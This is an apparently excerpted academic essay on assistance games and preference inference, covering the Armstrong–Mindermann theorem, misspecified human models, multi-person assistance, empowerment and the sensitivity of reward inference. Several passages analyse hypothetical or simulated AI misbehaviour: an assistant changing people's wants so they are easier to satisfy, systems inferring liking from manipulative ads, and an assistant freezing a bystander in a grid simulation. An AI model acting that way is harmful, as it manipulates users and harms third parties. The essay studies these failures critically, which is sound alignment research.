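The cake example started with two human models to compare. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could conclude about a person's preferences without a human model. They assume the observer already knows exactly how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

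They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a complete pattern of behaviour. The planner serves as the human model and contains all the person's skills, biases and weaknesses. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual pattern of behaviour.

The theorem is that for every pattern of behaviour π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So the observer cannot rule out any reward function, even after seeing everything the person would ever do. The observer also learns little about the planner, since every planner that produces π for some reward function remains possible.

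Suppose the person takes cake when tired and fruit when rested. The sensible reading is that they want to eat healthily and have less self-control when tired. Armstrong and Mindermann give three degenerate pairs that fit just as well:

- **(p_π, 0).** The person wants nothing. Every outcome has a reward of zero, and the planner produces cake when tired and fruit when rested regardless. An assistant that believed this would have no reason to do anything for the person.
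- **(p_g, R_π).** The person wants exactly what they do. R_π gives 1 point for cake when tired and for fruit when rested, and nothing for any other choice. The planner p_g is greedy, which means that it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. An assistant that believed this would help the person carry on as before, and would never recognise a mistake.
- **(−p_g, −R_π).** The person hates everything they do. Each of their actual choices costs them a point, and their planner always picks the worst action available. An assistant that believed this would try to stop them from doing whatever they usually do.

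Every pair, including the sensible one, also has a reversed version. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So if (p, R) fits the person, (−p, −R) does too, and in that version the person wants the opposite of everything in R and always acts against their own wants.

This puts a limit on how safely an assistant can act. The regret of a strategy is the value of the best possible strategy minus the value of the one chosen. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that for any strategy σ the assistant might follow,

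max over R of Regret(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Regret(σ′, R)

Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half the worst regret possible. Under the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst strategies, the assistant's regret is its distance from the top of that gap, and if the reward is reversed, its regret is its distance from the bottom. These distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more.

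### Why simplicity does not help

The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations, but this does little to rule out the degenerate and reversed pairs. "Wants to eat healthily but weakens when tired" sounds simpler than "always does the opposite of what they want", but Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair (its Kolmogorov complexity). The simplest pair that fits the person produces their behaviour when its planner is run on its reward function, so a program for the behaviour is hardly longer than a program for that pair. Each degenerate pair needs only a few more instructions, such as "ignore the reward and produce this behaviour", so all three are almost as simple as any explanation can be. A reversed pair needs only a couple more minus signs than the original.

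This reasoning assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could invent a language that makes the sensible pair the shortest, but the designer of that language would already have to know which pair that is. They also find that measures that count a program's running time don't solve the problem.

They conjecture, with some evidence but no proof, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A full description of a real person's planner would have to include the exact size of every bias. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Any particular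 reading of a person therefore seems to contain information that isn't in their behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because a rule that can't tell a want from its opposite is not much use to an assistant.

### Sincere help in the wrong direction

Suppose someone snatches their hand away from a hot stove. We would normally infer that they dislike being burned and acted sensibly. Their action is also consistent with wanting to be burned and always doing the opposite of what would achieve it. An assistant that accepted this second explanation would hold the person's hand against the stove, believing that this helps them get what they want.

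Batson defines concern as a motive to promote the *perceived* welfare of the person in need. If that is all concern requires, this assistant has it, even though its conduct looks exactly like cruelty. It promotes the welfare it perceives and, unlike a con artist, gains nothing for itself. Human concern rarely goes this wrong, because people share many assumptions about what is good for each other. The uncle misjudged his niece's interest in chemistry, but he never doubted that she would rather be well than ill.

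An assistant can also reach a reversed conclusion from an ordinary human model. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In one simulation, the person can only choose between two long routes through lava, and takes the slightly better one. The robot wrongly believes that the person turned down shorter routes with less lava, so it concludes that they like long walks and lava. The robot interprets choices with the standard noisily rational formula, and its only mistake is about which other routes the person could have taken.

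A defender of the separation claim can reply that these assistants have badly false beliefs but the right aim. Within the game this is true by definition, because a random draw of θ fixes what the human wants before play begins. But nobody draws a θ for a real person. The theorem shows that a real person's behaviour doesn't reveal what they truly want, even if we prefer simple explanations of it, though it doesn't show that they lack true wants. This is enough to undermine the idea that the assistant's aim is meaningful without a human model. Without one, every reward function fits the person's behaviour, and every way of treating the person is best under some reward function, so the instruction to maximise the person's reward rules nothing out.

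### What could settle what the person wants

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, because people constantly judge what others want and where they are irrational, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These **normative assumptions**, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. "People dislike being burned" is an obvious candidate, and a designer who builds it in rules out the reversed reading of the hand on the stove.

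This reply covers many cases, since most of everyday life is about as clear as the stove. But a designer's assumptions still determine which of the many possible rewards the assistant will serve. The reply also works only where people agree. Evans and colleagues' judges disagreed about the donuts, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

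The person could also tell the assistant what they want. Freedman and colleagues use a framework in which a sentence, a correction or a demonstration is a choice from a set of things the person could have said or done, and the robot interprets all of them through a human model. Suppose the cake eater says "I'd like to eat healthily", and the assistant assumes that 90 per cent of health-minded people would say this, but so would 30 per cent of cake lovers, because it sounds good. Health-minded people are then three times as likely to say it. The assistant that was 98 per cent sure the person wants cake is still 95 per cent sure after hearing this. An assistant that was undecided between the two human models goes from about 50 to 75 per cent in favour of health.

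Speech therefore helps most when the assistant already doubts its human model. Another advantage of speech over watching is that people can describe their own weaknesses. A statement like "I keep giving in" is evidence about the planner as well as the reward. But deciding how far to believe such statements requires another assumption about people.

An assistant could also run tests. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. The observer sees only the choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that a user who misreads results at a fixed rate behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a world with different success rates. For example, a user who mistakes every success for a failure and every failure for a success, and whose two options succeed 80 and 40 per cent of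 the time, will act just like an unbiased user whose options succeed 20 and 60 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell which option works better.

Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news about something they already believe in. The observer secretly makes one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who started out confident enough keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work on a user who recognises every failure but overlooks some successes, because a run of failures looks the same to that user as to an unbiased one. The test also requires the assistant to make things go wrong for the person, and it can only distinguish between human models that a designer has already written down.

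Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he will win. These opposite desires lead to the same action. If observers could read the procedure in her head, they could see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence. But they would first have to know which parts of the procedure stand for each, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

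### Learning people's biases from data

Evans and colleagues add biases to the human model by hand. Their program models many possible people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how random their choices are and how strongly they prefer immediate rewards. In the version with temptation, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. Only some of these people foresee that they will give in to temptation. The program then infers wants and biases together from what the person does.

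With a good model of a person's mistake, an observer can even use the mistake as evidence of what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. This approach works well for biases the designer has thought of.

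Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of simulated people who moved around small grids with good and bad squares. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some misjudged risks and some planned perfectly, and each type also had a noisier version. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They measured how much of the available reward a system could get by acting on the wants it had inferred.

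| What the system takes for granted about the person | Share of possible reward obtained, on average |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67% |
| They are noisily rational | 80% |
| Their wants are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| They are close to perfect, with biases to be learned | 86% |
| Only that they plan the same way each time | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the system was given known wants or started by assuming that people plan almost perfectly. The system given neither recovered almost nothing about what people wanted, as expected from the theorem. Yet it was the best at predicting what people would do next. With the perfect planners, it predicted 72 per cent of actions in new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the system that started from near-perfect planning. An assistant can therefore predict someone's actions well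 without understanding what they want.

Steinhardt and Evans (2017) give an everyday version of this problem in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring work will predict their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results because the neural network planned poorly, and its errors outweighed the gains from learning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) largely removes that obstacle by dropping the planner and training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples in which the reward is known. On the 2019 benchmark, this method recovers nearly all the available reward for every kind of simulated person. It also worked in a simulated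 robotics task where the demonstrator only gestured towards where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered on average 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true rewards.

What these methods restore depends on who supplies the known wants, which in the experiments came from the simulator. The method also requires that the new behaviour come from the same kind of people in the same kind of situation as the examples. Data can replace a detailed theory of human error, but for a real assistant somebody would first have to judge what a large number of people really wanted when they acted as they did, and that judgement requires normative assumptions.

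### What a designer can get wrong

**Misspecification** is a mismatch between the assistant's built-in assumptions and the real person, which the assistant cannot correct by updating. It can occur in the human model, the set of possible wants, the prior, the choice of what counts as the person, and the assumption that wants stay fixed.

The human model can be wrong about what a person noticed or knew, as well as about their biases. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a cafe without knowing that it has already closed. An observer who assumes they knew will infer that they like walks. Steinhardt and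 Evans also simulate a woman who cares about a tedious task but leaves it until the last of nine days. After six days, a model that allows only for random error assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability.

The set of possible wants may leave out the real ones, as with Russell's robot, which is certain that a paperclip is worth at least 25 cents. A deeper problem is that the person's wants may not have the form the set requires. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from an assistance game in which a single number measures how good each outcome is for the person, so the person can rank any two outcomes. Someone who cannot rank a better career against living near their parents doesn't fit this model. *The Specification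 Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that if some values really can't be compared, the "true utility function" the assistant tries to estimate does not exist. In that case, the separation claim fails for such a person, because the assistant's beliefs are about something that doesn't exist.

A poor prior does less damage, because if the human model is sound, enough evidence will outweigh any prior that doesn't rule out the truth, as in the coffee example. The prior also matters to the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that both players know the prior, so either can work out what the assistant believes at each moment. A person who wrongly thinks the assistant started with an open mind may stop teaching it too soon.

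The designer also has to decide what counts as the person. Steinhardt and Evans ask whether a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex has expressed a value, or whether this was something the pilot's body did. They also note that companies mostly have short records of many people, and few long records of one. If the seven cakes and three pieces of fruit came out of a shared fridge, they might show two people with simple tastes, neither of whom struggles with temptation. Even with one person, the designer has to choose which preferences count. Evans and colleagues measure what people want by how they would value things without impatience. This favors the person's plan to go to the cafe over the same person's choice in front of the donuts, and they could not have learned from any observation that they should favor it.

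Finally, θ is fixed in the basic game, but people's wants change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow for this, and in one version the person's wants can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. But their score counts whatever the person wants in each round, so it cannot show whether a change was for the better. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a work of economic theory, suggests that this depends on why the preferences changed. The earlier preferences seem the right standard if someone gives in to temptation, but the later ones do if the change comes from illness or parenthood.

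The question becomes pressing when the assistant can change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the products and conclude that they like the products. They also show that an assistant could have a reason to change people even if it doubts that the new wants would count. Suppose the assistant can achieve 0.3 for a person as they are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It could instead change them into someone who is very easy to satisfy, which would be worth 1 if the new wants count and 0.25 if the old ones do. If the assistant gives the new wants a 10 per cent chance of counting, changing the person has an expected value of 0.325, so it will do it. Because the assistant chooses the new wants, it can look for the ones that are easiest to satisfy. The instruction to maximise the person's reward doesn't forbid this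 unless the designer has already decided which wants are the person's own.

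## The case that maximising a person's reward is not concern for that person

On a third view of assistance games, the assistant isn't concerned for the person even if its human model is perfect and it knows exactly what they want. The design commits the assistant to getting the person what they want, but it leaves out feeling, and it may also leave out the person's good and everyone else.

### An aim without feelings

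Empathic concern, as Batson defines it, is an emotion, and an objective function has no emotions. The philosopher Darwall (2002) argues in *Welfare and Rational Care* that wanting someone's good is not enough to count as caring about them. Someone who cares about a miserable friend feels sad on the friend's behalf, whereas someone who only wanted the friend's welfare to be high would feel frustrated or disappointed, as people do when any wish fails. John Stuart Mill thought that people come to want money for its own sake because they associate it with other things they want. A desire for someone's welfare could arise in the same way, without any concern for the person. The assistant's objective looks much like such a desire.

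One reply is that only the functional role of concern matters for safety, so an assistant that reliably promotes a person's welfare is safe whether or not it feels anything. Some definitions of concern fit this reply, including the one in the research review that equates concern with a motivation. Metapsychology's review of *Welfare and Rational Care* likewise says that caring for someone ordinarily means having concern for her and desiring her good. Darwall thinks concern is distinct from that desire because people want a friend's good because they care about the friend, not the reverse. The dispute is part of a much older debate about the proper role of emotion in a good person's character, which Sverdlik (1999), in *Compassion and Sympathy as Moral Motivation*, says philosophers have had since Plato.

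The reply seems right about sadness. A person may need emotions to notice that a friend is in trouble, but an ideal assistant already considers everything that affects the reward. The reply works less well against another of Darwall's claims, that people who care want a friend's good *for the friend's sake*. An assistant that aims only at high reward might change a person into someone who is easier to satisfy, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's example, and few people would call that helping a friend. This difference affects how the assistant behaves, so it matters for safety even if feelings don't.

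### What people want and what is good for them

A more serious objection is that concern aims at a person's good, which can differ from what the person wants. Darwall describes a depressed person who would rather stay home and sleep than go out with friends. The person agrees that going out would be better for them but sees no reason to care, because they don't think they are worth caring about. An assistant that answers this person's invitations according to their preferences will learn to decline every invitation.

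A better human model could reveal that the cake eater wanted to eat healthily, but it doesn't help with the depressed person, because they are getting what they want. Darwall also imagines someone who loathes themselves so much that they treat a benefit to themselves as a reason *against* doing something. If Russell showed this person films of two possible lives, they might choose the worse one.

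A designer could tell the assistant to ignore wants that come from depression, much as economists exclude choices people make under addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that such corrections always bring in ethical ideas from outside the preferences. A list of someone's preferences doesn't include the reasons for them, so it can't show which ones to ignore. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. The new preferences aren't better informed than the old ones, so asking what a well-informed person would want doesn't settle which to serve.

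Sometimes an assistant should help a person get what they want even when it goes against their own good. Darwall mentions parents who provide things for their children that will benefit them only decades after the parents are dead. If a person's good were whatever they value, they could sacrifice it only through weakness of will. An assistant that helps these parents may leave them worse off, and most people would still want it to help.

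If an angry person wants to ruin a colleague's career, the two-player game counts the colleague's suffering as a gain, because it lacks Russell's condition against harming others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest aligning an assistant with the ideal of a *good assistant* rather than with one person's preferences. Such an assistant might try to talk the angry person out of it, and might refuse to harm the colleague directly. It would still learn each user's preferences, but its standards for helping would come from what people judge to be good assistance.

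The standard reply is that an assistant is paternalistic if it puts people's good above their wishes. Darwall takes this worry seriously and distinguishes care from respect. When a toddler refuses broccoli, a caring parent need only consider what the refusal shows about the toddler's good, such as how upsetting the meal will be. Once the child is a competent adult, their wishes count in their own right, and a parent who still considers only their good is paternalistic. Respect can be a reason not to press someone to give up an unhealthy habit, even if the habit is harming them.

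On this account, an assistance game comes closer to respect than to care. Darwall says the same of moral theories that count everyone's preferences equally. The match is imperfect because respect also limits how one may treat people. An assistant that manipulates someone into wanting things that are easier to provide may score well in the game without respecting them.

The charge of paternalism has force in the depressed person's case, because somebody has to decide what is good for them. Darwall gives the example of a novelist who happily believes that their book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for the novelist. A designer who tells an assistant to promote people's good must take sides in such disputes on behalf of every user. The assistant could reasonably compromise by telling the depressed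 person that an evening out would probably help, then letting them decide. The charge doesn't apply in the colleague's case, because refusing to help ruin someone else's career protects a third party, not the user.

### Several people, one assistant

If an assistant should be concerned for the colleague as well as the user, it has to weigh them against each other. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people, each with a private reward function. The assistant combines these into a single objective using a rule the designer chooses. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to one flatmate and 1 to another, and a second plan is worth 5 and 4. The assistant would choose the first plan if the rule is to maximise the total reward (11 to 9), but the second if the rule is to maximise the reward of whoever does worst (4 to 1).

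A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi narrows the choice. If every person and the assistant follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and the assistant prefers whatever they all prefer, it must maximise

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. But the theorem doesn't say what the weights are. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, on the grounds that a fair judge would imagine being equally likely to be anyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that comparing one person's gains with another's needs further ethical justification.

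Watching people doesn't supply the weights either. In the noisily rational formula, behaviour depends only on the value of each action multiplied by β, which measures how carefully the person chooses. Someone with β at 1 who values coffee 2 units above tea therefore behaves exactly like someone with β at 2 who values it 1 unit above tea, so an assistant can't tell from their choices that the first person's preference is stronger. Fickinger and colleagues avoid the problem in one of their models by assuming that each person's rewards for all the options add up to 1, which is a decision about fairness that no observation could confirm.

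Even with that assumption, people's choices can hide the best option. Suppose two flatmates each value dinners A, B and C at 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and a third values them at 0, 0.45 and 0.55. B has the highest total, 1.35, against 1.0 for A and 0.65 for C. But if everyone always picks their favourite, the assistant sees only A and C chosen. Fickinger and colleagues prove that an assistant that watches such people and then settles on a choice can keep losing value every round.

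People may also gain by misleading the assistant. Suppose one flatmate likes the room at 18 degrees and another at 22, and the assistant sets the heating to the average of what they choose. If the first chooses 18, the second can get 22 by choosing 26. Fickinger and colleagues found the same tactic in a simulation where a robot watches two people move around a grid and infers a single reward function from both. The second person did best by behaving honestly when their interests overlapped, but if the first person valued something the second didn't care about, the second did better by taking a path that exaggerated what they wanted.

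Fickinger and colleagues show that this problem is general by adapting the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting. Their result covers systems that don't use chance, and people who care much more about what the robot will do later than about what happens while they are demonstrating. In these cases, everyone can have a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if one person decides everything or there are just two possible outcomes. So when people have separate payoffs, they can lose the reason the original game gave them to teach honestly.

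Lying becomes less attractive if people get the outcomes of the choices they demonstrate. Suppose someone's favourite option is worth 0.5 to them and the next best 0.3, and they control the robot for a number of rounds before it makes one choice of its own. If they choose something other than their favourite in more than a tenth of the rounds, they lose at least 0.02 per round on average. Influencing the robot's choice can gain them at most 0.5, so over 25 or more rounds, lying this often can't leave them better off. But during those rounds the robot serves one person at a time, when it could be serving everyone.

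A defender can reply that human concern doesn't come with weights either. A parent who loves two children still has to decide whose school to live near, and nobody thinks the difficulty means the parent doesn't care. This is a good reply to the claim that missing weights show missing concern, but it doesn't show that only learning about people remains once the aim is fixed, because the weights are part of the aim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer people to agree on standards for many different AI systems rather than have one system maximise a weighted total for everyone.

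### Keeping people's options open

Some researchers avoid the question of what people want by having the assistant increase what they are able to do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a measure called **empowerment**:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions the person could take from state s, and S_T is the state of the world T steps later. The mutual information, I, measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that later state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in T steps. Opening a door to a new room increases it, but opening a second door to the same room doesn't.

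Unlike an assistance game, this design involves very little perspective-taking. The assistant has a fixed aim of giving the person more control, which plays the role of concern. It doesn't need to know whether the cake eater wants cake or health, because it can keep both cake and fruit in the kitchen.

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. One version inferred the goal from the person's movements. When it had only two goals to consider and one was right, it always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When neither was right, it succeeded only 55 per cent of the time. Sometimes it put a block on top of the real goal, and the person then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing new. The empowering assistant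 succeeded every time, though the person took 4.8 steps. Empowerment is therefore safer unless the list of possible goals is short and correct, in which case inferring the goal is faster.

They also had 20 people play a difficult game in which they land a spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's training included a rough measure of empowerment, compared with 17 per cent when it didn't. But if empowerment counted for too much, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because landing, like almost anything worth doing, reduces the player's options.

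In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) compare an empowering assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make choices rather than prescribing the best outcome. They measure the control people have when they behave as usual, not the most they could have. In a cooking game with a simulated human partner, their assistant scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 39 for one that inferred rewards and 69 for one that acted randomly. They also prove that empowerment and reward are linked over long periods, but the proof assumes that people's rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, so the guarantee that the assistant helps still depends on an assumption about what people want, even though it doesn't infer this. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a couple who have a child will have fewer options for holidays, and that an assistant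 shouldn't discourage them from having one for that reason.

More recently, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to a language model that helps people write code. They trained it to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice. In a study, 18 programmers preferred the model to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. The researchers describe empowerment as a stand-in for the person's reward in an assistance game.

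An empowering assistant would keep the invitation open for the depressed person, as a friend would, but unlike a friend it would have no reason to encourage them to accept. It could make the outcome of the malicious wish worse, since someone with more control over the world can do more harm.

Helping one person can also take control away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moves boxes around a small grid to help a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. They counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted randomly. Each row of the table covers 100 grids.

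| What the assistant can do | Assistant infers the user's goal | Assistant increases the user's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 49% | 43% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 61% | 56% |
| Move any box | 58% | 31% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 96% | 27% |

The assistant that inferred goals repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. In another grid, boxes trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user's goal never appeared in that spot. These percentages show how often the bystander lost control, not how much control they lost. The simulated user also cared only about reaching goals. Many real users would hate to see a stranger frozen, and an assistant that knew this would take it into account, but the bystander's safety would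 then depend on how much the user cared about them.

When Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, the bystander gained control in 52 per cent of the grids where they had previously lost it. This reduced the user's reward. Weighting the two people equally was again a choice, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

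### Learning to care from people who do

An AI system could also learn how much to care about others by watching how people treat each other. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, had 300 Americans play an online game in which they cooked onion soup for points. Another cook, really a computer program, had to walk further for onions. Players could pass it an onion, but this took time away from their own soup. Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players.

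The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group. Relative to a value of 1 for having onions in one's own pot, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 to the Latino group and 0.08 to the White group. The researchers then gave these values to AI agents in a new task, where an agent could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino group's values donated more often. The researchers had to tell the agents that money in one task corresponds to onions in the other. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents behaved as the two groups would have. The groups also differed in other ways, such as the proportion of women (52 and 78 per cent), so culture may not explain the whole difference.

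This method seems to supply the weight for other people, learned from observation, that the game with several people lacked. But it measures how much people actually shared, and one group's weight is more than three times the other's. Players also shared more after the other cook had shared with them, so even one group has no single weight. The learned agents also have payoffs of their own, unlike an assistant in an assistance game. An agent that learned from people who never shared gave others a weight of zero, which makes the con artist possible again. Oliveira and colleagues warn that the same method could teach a system a group's prejudices.

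Beren Millidge has argued, more optimistically, that caring follows from understanding. On his account, brains learn to predict how rewarding a situation will be, and "I am happy" and "my friend is happy" are similar enough for the good feeling to spread from one to the other. Byrnes rejects this in *Against empathy-by-default*. Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody who likes feta goes on liking tofu for that reason once they have tasted it. Similarly, a brain soon learns that eating fills its owner up and that watching a friend eat does not. Any confusion between the two might last for a moment in early childhood before learning corrected it.

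Byrnes accepts that people use some of the same brain cells to think about their own happiness and someone else's, and that this overlap may contribute to caring, but argues that caring also requires specific mechanisms that evolved for social life. One reader of the essay described modelling an opponent's dismay at a sudden comeback in a strategy game, and smiling about it. The argument is mostly common sense and has no experiments behind it, but it fits what Batson says about chess players and negotiators. It is also compatible with the listening experiments, since the people who felt concern without prompting had the evolved mechanisms. AI systems do not inherit these mechanisms, so if Byrnes is right, even a system that models people extremely well will not care about them unless something else in its design or training makes it care.

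## How much a small error in the human model costs the person

Defenders of the separation claim expect small errors of understanding to do little harm. Their argument covers errors in the assistant's beliefs about θ, but a slight mistake in the human model might make those beliefs badly wrong. The example of the assistant that filled the kitchen with cake doesn't show whether this can happen, because that assistant's mistake was large. It assumed that a health-minded person takes cake on 27 per cent of days, when the real figure was 70 per cent.

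*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically remove all errors from the human model, except possibly in very narrow domains. If small errors can be disastrous, improving the model may never make an assistant safe.

### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in a human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour:

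D = Σ P\*(a | s, θ) × ln(P\*(a | s, θ) ÷ P(a | s, θ))

P\* is the probability that the person takes action a, P is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all actions. D is zero if the model is exactly right. If someone takes cake 70 per cent of the time, a model that puts the probability at 60 per cent has a divergence of about 0.02, and one that puts it at 27 per cent has a divergence of 0.40.

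They begin with a discouraging theorem about actions that vary continuously, such as turning a dial. Take any human model, any set of observed actions and any divergence, however small. There is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the model in every situation, but whose θ the assistant gets wrong by at least half the greatest distance between any two possible values. (The paper states this for squared distances, which is slightly too strong, since an estimate in the middle of the range can't be wrong by more than half the range.)

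For example, suppose an assistant sees someone turn a heating dial to its maximum and infers that they like warmth. In fact they like the cold, but have an odd attraction to settings at or very near the maximum. This range is so narrow that they hardly ever choose a setting in it, so the quirk barely changes their behaviour overall, but the only setting the assistant saw was in that range.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the observations fall. They then prove a more encouraging result. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error satisfies

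E[‖θ̂ − θ‖²] ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

where θ̂ is the assistant's estimate and D is now an average over the situations the person actually meets. The condition concerns the graph of the logarithm of an action's probability against θ. The graph must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as the positive number c requires, so it can have only one peak. In plain words, if an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again as θ rises further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because they have come to like chocolate even more.

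The bound follows from comparing how well θ̂ and the true θ explain the person's behaviour. With plenty of data, the true θ falls short of a perfect explanation by exactly D, the error in the human model, so the assistant's estimate θ̂ can explain the behaviour better than the true θ by at most D. The bend in the graph means that if the true θ is at distance d from the best-fitting value, θ̂, it must explain the behaviour worse by at least (c ÷ 2) × d². This gap can't exceed D, so d² is at most 2D ÷ c.

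Let θ be how much more a person values cake than fruit, on a scale from −1 to 1. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality, with β at 1, expects someone with a θ of 0.41 to take cake 60 per cent of the time. Suppose this person takes it 70 per cent of the time because the cakes are at the front of the counter. The assistant will conclude that θ is 0.85, an error of 0.44. Here c is about 0.2, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.47. Because the bound applies to the squared distance, a designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the largest error the bound allows.

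The bound is weak when c is small, which happens when what people want barely affects what they do. If health-minded people took cake on 49 per cent of days and cake lovers on 51 per cent, an error of two percentage points in the model could make one group look like the other.

The condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where the value of moving up is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Moving up is best only if θ is below 4 or above 6, so an observer who sees someone move up can't tell whether θ is low or high. They warn that a designer who relied on the bound in such a case could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

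### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction on three grids of 8 by 4 squares. A simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3, past squares of lava, or settle for a nearer spot worth 1. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going astray. The observer inferred the value of the goal, which could be anything from 1 to 4, by assuming that the person was noisily rational. But some simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray, and others cared too little about later rewards. Small divergences from the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

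They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly.

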